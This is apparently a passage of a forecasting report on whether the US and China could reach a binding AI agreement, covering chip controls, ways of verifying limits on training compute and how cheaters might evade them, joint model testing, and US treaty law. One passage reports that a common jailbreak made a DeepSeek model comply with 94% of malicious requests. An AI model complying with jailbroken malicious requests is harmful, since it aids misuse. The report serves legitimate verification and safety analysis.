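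### Could tighter controls make a deal easier?

Some people who want international limits also favour tight controls. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a 2024 essay that democracies should use their lead to bargain, by denying rivals chips and the equipment to make them, then offering the benefits of advanced AI to countries that gave up competing. Amodei has a commercial interest in holding back Chinese competitors, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Washington can't offer China access to chips in return for a promise if China already has all the chips it wants.

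Another argument concerns enforcement. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that computing power is easier to govern than most inputs to AI because it is detectable and countable, and because a few companies dominate the supply chain. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose relies on governments being able to find and monitor large collections of chips. If nearly all advanced chips come from a few known suppliers, it is much harder for a country to train a forbidden model in secret. Washington could learn more through the November rule, which requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users. Technology that checks a chip's location might add to this information.

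Both arguments weaken if China builds a large chip industry of its own. Washington would then have less to offer, and inspectors would have to track chips from factories that no American company supplies. In his CNBC interview after Shenzhen, which AsiaOne reported, Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s as it tried to build such an industry, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Tight controls alone do not easily explain this effort, since Beijing held back from buying the H200 even after Washington had agreed to its sale. However, a stronger Chinese industry could instead make Beijing more willing to sign, because a deal would no longer fix it so firmly in second place.

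There is also little sign that the administration is using chips to bargain for AI limits. Bessent said in the same interview that Trump had taken a "very firm line" on keeping the H200 as the most advanced chip China could buy. He presented the understanding on military AI as separate from the competition between the two countries, and mentioned no chip concession in return for it. A week before the rule, Chinese experts quoted in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) had urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as leverage. They were discussing trade, the area where both governments have used controls as leverage so far.

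### Which changes should move the forecast

The most informative change would be for the United States to explicitly trade a chip control for a Chinese commitment on AI. For instance, it might license a chip better than the H200 after China let foreign inspectors examine its largest training runs. Each government would give up something its own security officials value, and each could stop if the other did not deliver. Suppose such an exchange had a 20% chance of appearing by the end of 2027 if an agreement were coming, and a 2% chance if not. Seeing it would then raise a 5% forecast to about 34%, while not seeing it by that date would lower the forecast only to 4.1%. For the exchange to count, both governments would have to publish the link, because an American official could claim after any chip sale that China had promised something in return.

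A Chinese decision to suspend the AI dialogue over chips would be strong evidence against an agreement. China set a precedent in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan. If the chance of a suspension is 5% when an agreement is coming and 20% when none is, a suspension would lower the forecast from 5% to 1.3%. China's 17 November threat of countermeasures deserves much less weight. No public evidence connects the rule to the apparent absence of a November round of AI talks, which already had no date when the rule came out. If Beijing later blames the rule for the gap, a forecaster should revise the earlier update for the missing meeting instead of adding a second one.

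The Senate is considering a bill that would let Congress review licences to sell advanced chips to China. If it becomes law, Trump or his successor would find it harder to trade chips for a Chinese commitment, though China might trust an offer more if Congress had already accepted it. The first effect seems more important while there is no deal for Congress to review, so passage should lower the forecast slightly.

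Most other chip news is not a reason to change the forecast. The guidance of 31 May 2026, which came within weeks of the Beijing summit, looked like a larger tightening than it was. It restated a licence requirement dating from November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026). Changes in the number of H200s that Beijing admits reflect how it balances its need for computing power against its wish for independence. Even if all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong crossed into the mainland next month, the most likely explanation would be that Chinese companies needed them.

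## Technology for checking limits on AI computing

Export licences control where chips may go, but an agreement to limit AI would also have to cover how chips are used. Governments would need to know where the advanced chips are, whether any large group of them is training a new model, and whether data centres report their work accurately. No existing system could verify all of this to a rival government's satisfaction, although engineers have built prototypes of several parts of such a system.

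### How much computing a cheat would need

A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban training runs of more than $10^{24}$ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above $10^{22}$. Companies have already completed larger runs than the draft would allow. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train. The draft would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

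If a hidden site ran its H100s at half their top speed of 990 trillion operations per second, it would reach the two thresholds in these times:

| Hidden H100s | Time to $10^{22}$ operations | Time to $10^{24}$ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days |
| 10,000 | 34 minutes | 56 hours |

Inspectors would have plenty of time to find a banned training run under the 16-chip limit, but about three weeks if the run used 1,000 chips at a secret site. Better training methods would also let a violator get a more capable model from the same number of operations, so the thresholds might have to fall over time.

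### Finding the chips

A chip registry would list each advanced chip's serial number, owner and location. New chips would be easier to register than those already in use, because inspectors could record most of them at a handful of factories. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need.

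Millions of chips have already left those factories. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the data centres that house only about 15%. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could probably do better. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site slightly too small for satellites to spot could finish a banned run in under three days. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous models needed less computing. Most of the measures in the eight proposals they compared deal with sites that inspectors already know about.

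Registry entries can be false, so governments would also want to check where a chip is now, and signal delay offers a cheap way to do it. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key from its manufacturer, and the server times the reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 1 millisecond, the chip can be no further away than

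$$\frac{1 \text{ ms} \times 300 \text{ km/ms}}{2} = 150 \text{ km}$$

Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, which reduces the distance to about 100 km. The 150 km figure is safer, since a cheater might have a faster connection than ordinary fibre.

This method can prove that a chip is near but not that it is far away, because a busy network also delays replies. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A reply in 2 milliseconds therefore rules out Shenzhen. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen or nearby on a slow network, and the owner would have to explain the delay. The test assumes that nobody has copied the chip's key or taken over the server.

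*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that engineers have already made a rudimentary version of this check work on H100s. It estimates that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. But a chip can't reply from a ship or a warehouse, so smugglers could still divert it before anyone installs it.

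Inspectors still have to examine some of the chips in person. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly planned to deceive inspectors, and the scheme included showing them dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the machines run. They also suggest telling owners to deliver randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours, which leaves little time to bring a chip back from another country. A treaty would presumably use a neutral office instead.

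### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing software that uses signal delay to estimate a chip's location, and it will reportedly introduce the software on its Blackwell chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would require exported chips to have some protection of this kind. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. That same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

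Nvidia's engineers apparently thought chip tracking was feasible, despite an industry group's doubts. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

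The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that signal delay is only one of about four kinds of mechanism it could choose. Commerce could settle for periodic audits, which owners could prepare for. On 18 November Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defence act, with the final text due in December.

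The bill's passage should raise the forecast of an agreement only slightly, because a government that wanted only to stop smuggling would also support the bill. If a law like this has a 60% chance of passing by the end of 2027 when an agreement is coming and a 50% chance when none is, its passage would raise a 5% forecast to 5.9%. The law would also give Washington a tracking system, but Beijing would probably not trust it as it stands, because an American company would control the software and Beijing is already wary of the H20 on security grounds.

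### Checking the declared work

To check what a data centre has done, an inspector needs records that the operator can't alter without being detected. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, but it doesn't reveal the file's contents. During training, the operator would regularly save the model's current state, along with the data and code, and send only the hashes of these files to the other government. If inspectors later asked for part of the record, they could use the hashes to check whether the operator had changed it.

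The chip can also sign the record to show where it came from. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that a limited version of these signed records is already available as open-source software. The UK AI Security Institute has used related chip features in a pilot for confidential model evaluations. The weakness is the chip's own security. Researchers working alone on small budgets have broken the protections of leading companies, and many flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

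An unaltered record may still describe training that never took place, so inspectors would rerun parts of the recorded training. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a form of this check in 2021, and Yonadav Shavit included it in a 2023 plan for enforcing rules on large training runs. The inspector picks some segments of the training at random. For each one, she loads the model saved at the start, runs the declared code on the declared data, and checks whether the result matches the model saved at the end.

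If 5% of the segments are false and the inspector replays 100, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} = 99.4\%$$

The chance of catching a false segment hardly depends on the length of the run, so 100 replays work about as well for a million segments as for ten thousand. The share of segments that are false matters much more.

| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 100 replays catch one | Replays needed for a 99% chance |
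|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | 90 |
| 1% | 63% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 4,603 |

These figures hold only if the operator hands over the hashes before learning which segments the inspector will pick, and if replaying a false segment always exposes it. If replaying exposes a false segment only half the time, the 99.4% falls to 92%.

Honest operators can fail checks too, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. Inspectors therefore have to accept an approximate match. If 1% of honest segments still fail, 100 replays will produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if governments treated every technical fault as cheating, and wants the parties to agree in advance how an investigation would proceed after a mismatch.

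### Looking for undeclared work

Replay can't reveal a training run that the operator left out of the record. To detect such a run, inspectors would have to account for everything the chips did.

One way to check limits on AI computing is to monitor the huge amounts of data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. A device called a network tap can copy or hash this data. In Cankaya's design, the taps hash all the traffic and the operator keeps the data. Inspectors then choose random samples, and a secure computer on the site checks whether the operator's declared work accounts for them. Inspectors learn only the result. Cankaya thinks that operators could add the taps to existing data centres and that the equipment should cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, ideally under 1%. Most of the design has not been built yet. Baker and colleagues caution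 that the most thorough taps would require companies to redesign the equipment next to the chips.

Measuring electricity use is a cruder check. A chip that secretly trains a model while also answering users' questions should draw more power than its declared work needs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes an experiment that recorded the current reaching a chip during declared work, declared training and several attempts to hide training. It appears to be the first to compare declared work with a pattern of power use measured outside the chip. Earlier work reached 98% accuracy with readings from the chips' own sensors, which a dishonest operator may control.

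Lucid Computing, a start-up, aims to estimate computing from power use to within 10%. If power were the only check, 1,000 chips' worth of undeclared work could fall within that margin in a data centre with 10,000 H100s. At the rate used earlier, 1,000 chips could complete a banned run in 23 days.

Inspectors would also need to stop anyone from bypassing the taps and sensors. A tamper-evident enclosure would help by showing if someone had opened it, even if it couldn't keep them out. Early versions of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), a proposal by James Petrie and colleagues, put the server in a sealed case and blocked it from running work that broke the agreed rules. This would prevent violations rather than report them afterwards, but whoever controlled the mechanism could also shut down a rival's data centres. Proposed safeguards include requiring several parties to approve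 any shutdown. Later FlexHEG work puts more emphasis on network taps.

None of these devices would help at an undeclared site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), another design for recording network traffic, explicitly leaves hidden chips to other methods. Monitoring the large sites would still make cheating harder. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that a secret laboratory might develop its methods on a few hidden chips but then want a large, monitored cluster for the final training run.

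Hidden sites also need staff, who might report them. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Suppose 300 people know about a banned project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 95%. With 30 people, it is 26%. A government would choose loyal people and watch them closely, so the true figures would probably be lower. AI also does a growing share of the work on new models, and a project that needs fewer people has fewer potential whistleblowers.

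### How far each method has come

A forecaster can track progress in five steps. A *paper design* is detailed enough for other engineers to criticise. A *prototype* works on real chips with a cooperative operator. *Adversarial testing* is complete when an independent team has tried to cheat the system and published its findings. In a *field trial*, the method runs for months in a working data centre. *Acceptance* means that the US and Chinese governments have both agreed to rely on it.

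Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes one of the more advanced efforts. The hardware engineering company is building a pilot that combines network taps and replay on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

| Method | Highest step reached | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Paper design | Companies and BIS hold partial records, but no international list exists |
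| Location by signal delay | Prototype | Rudimentary version on H100s |
| Signed records of work | Prototype | Limited open-source version |
| Replay of training segments | Prototype | Amodo's pilot, still in progress |
| Network monitoring | Prototype | The same pilot |
| Power sensors | Prototype | Experiments that include attempts to hide training |
| Tamper-evident enclosures | Paper design for AI servers | Nuclear inspectors already use tamper-evident cameras |
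| Inspectors | Field use by one government | American checks on exported chips |
| Satellite and energy data | Field use without the other side's consent | Epoch AI's search for data centres |
| Whistleblower programmes | Paper design for an AI treaty | Programmes in other fields |

No method has been accepted yet. A working demonstration, the usual measure of readiness, is especially weak evidence here because an honest operator has no reason to attack the equipment. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called for tests by people trying to cheat, and such tests are only now beginning. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out an 18-month project with 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. The institute decides how to attack the system without showing Lucid its plan, and the results will be public even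 if the system fails. Lucid says the system will not be good enough for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale it to 100,000 chips.

Estimates of how long the rest would take vary with the method. Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that governments could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. External devices such as network taps might take only months to design and install, while new security features inside chips would take several years to reach enough data centres. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks: chip security features, network taps, power and other physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They consider the layers that depend on people the quickest to set up, and expect that determined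 cheats could get around the technical ones until much more research is done.

Little money has gone into this technology. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and donors announced an expected $2 million to $10 million for chip-based mechanisms in 2025. Official involvement has mostly been limited trials and expressions of interest, including a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board. The United States and China do not appear to have announced a joint trial of any of these methods.

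### Technology or political will

Some researchers expect better verification to help bring about an agreement. Harack and colleagues note that new ways of checking missiles late in the Cold War widened the range of possible deals and eventually enabled the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. A government that would accept limits if its rival did too has good reason to refuse if it can't tell whether the rival is cheating. On this view, funding the development of network taps now could change which agreements diplomats can negotiate.

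Others think governments must want an agreement first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says verification could be a catalyst, but that putting it in place requires substantial political will. The test ban supports this view. Better earthquake data in 1962 did not settle the argument over inspections, and the 1963 treaty avoided that argument by leaving out underground tests.

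The main obstacle now seems to be political. Governments could already verify limits crudely by gathering the known chips in a few places, stationing inspectors there and switching off any machines they could not check. Scher and colleagues think their draft would work technically if governments adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist. Better technology would make an agreement less intrusive and less expensive, which should make it easier for a reluctant government to accept, but it can't do much to win over a government that doesn't want limits at all.

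Suppose there is a 10% chance that both governments will want a binding agreement early enough to meet the deadline, and a 50% chance that verification will be ready if they do. The chance of an agreement is then 5%. If the chance that verification is ready rose to 80%, the chance of an agreement would rise to 8%. Even perfect technology could not raise the forecast above 10% unless it also made the governments more willing. Having the technology ready matters more when the deadline is close, because governments that changed their minds in 2028 would not have five years to develop it.

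News of another prototype should therefore barely change a forecast, since private donors would pay for prototypes whether or not an agreement was coming. Spending by either government is better evidence if it funds checks on that government's own data centres as well as its rival's. The best sign would be a joint trial in which American and Chinese engineers installed the same monitoring equipment in a working data centre in each country. The nuclear verification experiment that the United States and the Soviet Union held in 1988 is a precedent. If an agreement was coming, such a trial might have a 15% chance of taking place by the end of 2028, compared with 1% if none was coming. On those assumptions, a trial would raise a 5% forecast to 44%, and the absence of one by then would lower it only to 4.3%.

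## China's part in joint testing of AI models

Checks on chips can show how much computing a company has used, but not what the resulting model can do. An agreement might instead limit models by what they can do, for example by forbidding the release of any model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen. The United States and China would then have to accept the same tests. Joint testing, in which bodies from several countries evaluate AI models with shared methods, is the obvious way to develop them. An international network has run three such exercises since 2024, all without China. The United States has said it expects to exchange testing practices with China, but no exchange appears to have become public.

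### Why two honest testers can disagree

Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of its attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will probably record a failure, while one who allows 20 has an 88% chance of seeing at least one success. The wording of the task and the tools available to the model also change the result. So the US government could call a model dangerous and the Chinese government could call it safe, even if both reported their tests accurately.

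Testing together exposes these differences before they become a diplomatic dispute. It also gives engineers in each country someone to call when a result looks wrong. Most important for a forecast, a government that lets outsiders test its own companies' models shows some willingness to be examined. It shows much less by helping to test another country's model.

### Three exercises without China

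Governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name. DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom's role as coordinator.

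The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its first joint testing exercise in November 2024, as a pilot on one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Members used two testing platforms, Inspect and Moonshot (not the Chinese AI company of that name). The lessons the network published were about method rather than the model's scores. Members had documented their procedures in enough detail to discuss how differences in procedure affected the results.

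The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry. The third, published that July, tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Its tasks covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

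The published participant lists for the second and third exercises include no Chinese body. They don't include the United States either, although it is a member and took part in the pilot. Membership is therefore a poor measure of participation, even for the country that produces most of the leading models.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers choosing tests, keeping settings and scoring comparable, and "capability elicitation", or getting a model to perform as well as it can. The guidance is advice for independent testers and doesn't require companies to do anything.

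China's absence from the network is weak evidence about China's intentions. The existing members presumably have a say in who joins, and China had no obvious institute to send when the network began.

### Who tests what in China

China gained roughly the kind of body it needs for joint testing in February 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) was launched around the time of the Paris AI summit. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) notes that CnAISDA does not test models itself, though several of its members do. CnAISDA's closest American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a government office that tests models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI,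 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought Beijing backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in global discussions.

The Chinese state has more direct power over models than CAISI does. The Cyberspace Administration of China requires security assessments from companies that develop large language models, and it decides through a registration system which services can open to the public. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that regulators still focus on whether a model's output breaks content rules, not on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, has also run a safety benchmark since April 2024 and has opened its 2026 round to companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) mentions a new test of how autonomously AI writes code.

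Chinese companies have mostly made promises. Seventeen of them signed voluntary safety commitments coordinated by an industry alliance, according to China Daily, and 13 signed a separate set on AI agents. When companies renewed the general commitments under CnAISDA in July 2025, DeepSeek was not among them. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* adds that no Chinese company had fulfilled the pledges it made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, though compliance was also uneven elsewhere.

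The more informative work comes from researchers. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. The laboratory also published test results, in which recent models crossed some yellow lines but no red ones.

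Concordia AI has since run a public platform that tracks the risks of leading models. Its *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stalled, and in August that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform in July, so changes in the tests may explain some of the increase. Publishing bad news is still a better sign than signing a pledge, but Concordia AI can't commit the Chinese government to anything.

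### Testing a rival's models

The US government already tests Chinese models without China's help. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek models that it had downloaded and run on its own computers. With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safeguards), one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Lutnick used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

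These evaluations may be accurate and useful, but they are intelligence about a competitor. The US government would want them whether or not it planned to sign an agreement, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. A pause in publishing them is equally weak evidence. According to Asia Society, officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop releasing evaluation reports while the government carried out a new executive order, so a lack of new reports on Chinese models since then is not a friendly gesture towards Beijing.

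Equal access would also require more of the United States than of China. Anyone can download DeepSeek and Kimi, so American testers need no permission. The leading American models are closed, and Chinese testers would need the developers' cooperation to examine them properly. Chinese researchers argue that serious safety assessment requires such access. Asia Society warns that Washington can easily read this as a request for sensitive technology, and that suspicion would be reasonable even if the researchers were sincere.

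### The exchange that Bessent expected

On 10 November 2026, a week before the Shenzhen meetings, Bessent said in a speech that the United States expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The parts of the speech quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) give no date for the exchange and don't specify which bodies would take part or whether they would test anything together. The passages on AI that the two governments published in September, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, don't mention testing.

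Nothing public appears to have followed by 6 December. AsiaOne's report of Bessent's 20 November remarks on the results of Shenzhen mentions nothing about testing, though it has him saying that America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on guardrails, but the outlet is minor and the phrase is vague. Specialists may have exchanged documents privately. The lack of news about testing overlaps with the lack of news about the November round of the AI dialogue, so it doesn't justify a second cut to the forecast.

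The phrase "best practices" could cause trouble. In May, Bessent talked of putting "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI and spreading them around the world. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) interpreted the remark as an attempt to set global norms. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan, wants the two countries to exchange evaluation methods but says China would reject frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua suggests technical exchanges on evaluation and joint or parallel exercises on AI risks. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), which collected both views, notes that they are not official policy. Still, both views suggest that an exchange would be easier to defend in Beijing if each side contributed methods.

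### A ladder of participation

Cooperation on testing can involve much more than a meeting. The table below lists steps from easiest to hardest. The probabilities are rough judgements about what the United States and China might do by the end of 2027, and the last column starts from the illustrative forecast of 5%.

| Step | What would count | Position on 6 December 2026 | Chance if an agreement is coming / if none is | Forecast if it happens / if it does not |
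|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Specialists from both governments' testing bodies hold a working meeting | Officials have met; no confirmed meeting of testing bodies | 70% / 50% | 6.9% / 3.1% |
| Shared methods | Both governments publish the same testing guidance | Bessent expected an exchange; nothing published | 40% / 20% | 9.5% / 3.8% |
| Parallel tests | Bodies in both countries test the same model and publish comparable results | None known | 25% / 5% | 21% / 4.0% |
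| Mutual access | Each side examines a model that the other has not released | None known | 10% / 1% | 34% / 4.6% |
| Agreed thresholds | A test result obliges either government to delay or restrict a model | None | 8% / 0.2% | 68% / 4.6% |

The United States and China have barely started on the first step. Asia Society reports that American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers even when both attended the same international meetings. The network reached the stage of parallel tests with its first exercise. The United States and Britain partly reached mutual access in late 2024, when their institutes jointly tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It was only partial because both companies were American.

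Each step usually includes the ones below it, so a forecaster should use only the highest one reached instead of multiplying the ratios. The top step is so close to a binding agreement that it would come too late to give much warning. Parallel tests are the most useful step to watch, because both governments could run them on a model anyone can download, without having to share secrets. If the model were Chinese and a Chinese state body published a result that embarrassed its maker, a forecaster should make a larger update than the table gives.

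An earlier sign would be Beijing choosing one body to deal with CAISI. Several ministries have a claim to AI safety, so choosing a single tester would disappoint some of them. The choice could also be awkward for Washington, which has put one leading candidate, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on its trade blacklist. Asia Society's analysts are watching for Zeng Yi, who heads a safety institute under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, to join the Chinese delegation.

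### Theatre, leaks and delay

Sceptics can fairly say that joint testing lets governments look responsible with little effort. They can choose an old model and easy questions, then publicise the meeting. The 2024 talks in Geneva give reason for caution. Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Asia Society is more critical of the American side and says that the talks relied on generalists from the White House and State Department. On either account, the talks did not bring together testers from both countries. The names and employers of the people who attend are therefore better evidence of serious joint testing than the title of the meeting.

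The danger of leaks is more serious. A detailed test of whether a model can help make biological weapons also shows what a weapon maker needs to know, and good elicitation methods can help a rival get more out of its own models. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute therefore recommends that testers explain their methods but withhold dangerous test questions and details of successful jailbreaks. The American executive order of June 2026 goes further by setting up a classified benchmark for AI's hacking abilities. Developers can volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Washington is putting much of its effort into the kind of testing that is riskiest to share with Beijing, whose hackers it accuses of targeting American infrastructure.

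The two governments could do some useful testing without revealing their secret questions. Each could run its own questions on the same downloadable model and compare only the conclusions, such as whether the model gives real help with a pathogen. Neither could check whether the other had tested properly, so they would also need a set of harmless questions to compare in full. Asia Society thinks that nuclear, biological and chemical risks may be the easiest place to begin, since neither government wants third parties to gain those abilities.

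In its two years, the network has produced three exercises and some guidance but no limit on any model, which supports the complaint that testing can go on for years without producing rules. But its members are mostly friendly governments that had little distrust to overcome, so even a modest parallel test would be a larger political step for Washington and Beijing. Such testing could still become a substitute for limits, as the fissile material talks show, unless the two governments also decide what should happen when a model fails a test.

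## US laws on frontier AI, and whether they must come first

If an American model failed a safety test agreed with China, the US government would have no clear legal power to stop its developer from releasing it in the United States. A common argument is that a government can't promise other countries that its developers will follow rules it has no power to impose. Because the United States has no federal law on frontier AI, the argument goes, a binding agreement must wait until Congress passes one. On this view, forecasters should watch Congress and give little weight to diplomacy.

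The United States could negotiate and sign an international AI agreement before passing a domestic law. It would need a new law to carry out most limits on AI, but it already has the legal authority to carry out some narrow commitments.

### Promising first and legislating later

The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997. Congress didn't pass the law that opened American chemical plants to international inspectors until October 1998, and inspections of commercial plants began only in 2000. For about three years, the government couldn't fully meet its obligations under the treaty. The 1998 law also weakened the treaty by letting the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

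The Senate was more careful with the Genocide Convention. It consented in February 1986 but told the president not to complete ratification until Congress had made genocide a federal crime, which Congress did in November 1988. In both cases the law came years after the negotiators had finished, so its absence during the talks did not indicate that they would fail.

The argument fits AI better than it fits nuclear testing. In 1963 the US government ran the tests itself, so Kennedy needed no statute to stop them. Private companies run the AI laboratories, and a treaty often can't bind them by itself, so an AI treaty would probably need a law from Congress to carry it out. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that some treaty obligations have no force in American courts until Congress passes such a law, and that the president can't give them that force by order.

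### Treaties and executive agreements

Most American agreements with other countries don't need the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty does. Congress can approve an agreement by ordinary legislation, as it did in 1972 for the first limits on American and Soviet missile launchers. The president can also make an executive agreement under his constitutional powers or those Congress has already given him. All of these can bind the United States under international law, so any of them would count as a binding agreement in the forecast.

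Domestic law on frontier AI could make it possible for a president to join an international agreement without a Senate vote. The United States joined the Minamata Convention, which limits mercury pollution, this way in 2013, because the Obama administration judged that existing American law was enough to comply. If Congress let a federal agency limit training runs for purely domestic reasons, a later president might accept matching international limits by executive agreement, without needing the votes of 67 senators. A 1961 law could prevent this. It forbids the president to limit American "armaments" in a militarily significant way without a treaty or the approval of Congress, and no court has decided whether a commercial AI model could be an armament.

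China would also worry about how long an executive agreement would last. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without the Senate, Trump left it, Biden rejoined and Trump left again. Presidents can leave full treaties too, as Trump did with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. But a president can't repeal a statute without Congress. Durability is therefore a better reason than legal necessity to want a domestic law first.

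### What the president can already promise

Export controls let the government restrict chip exports and some access to models. In June 2026, it suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 without needing a frontier AI statute. Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report their largest training runs.

Powers like these could support a narrow deal, such as one to keep the most dangerous models away from terrorists. None of them clearly lets the government stop an American company from training a model for domestic use, or make the company admit Chinese inspectors. Even the federal reviews of new models that Trump ordered in June are voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). So the premise that Washington lacks the necessary power is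 roughly right for limits on training but mostly wrong for limits on exports.

### Negotiating with two audiences

In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains both with a foreign government and with the people at home who must approve the result. He used the term "win-set" for the set of deals that could win approval at home. An agreement is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

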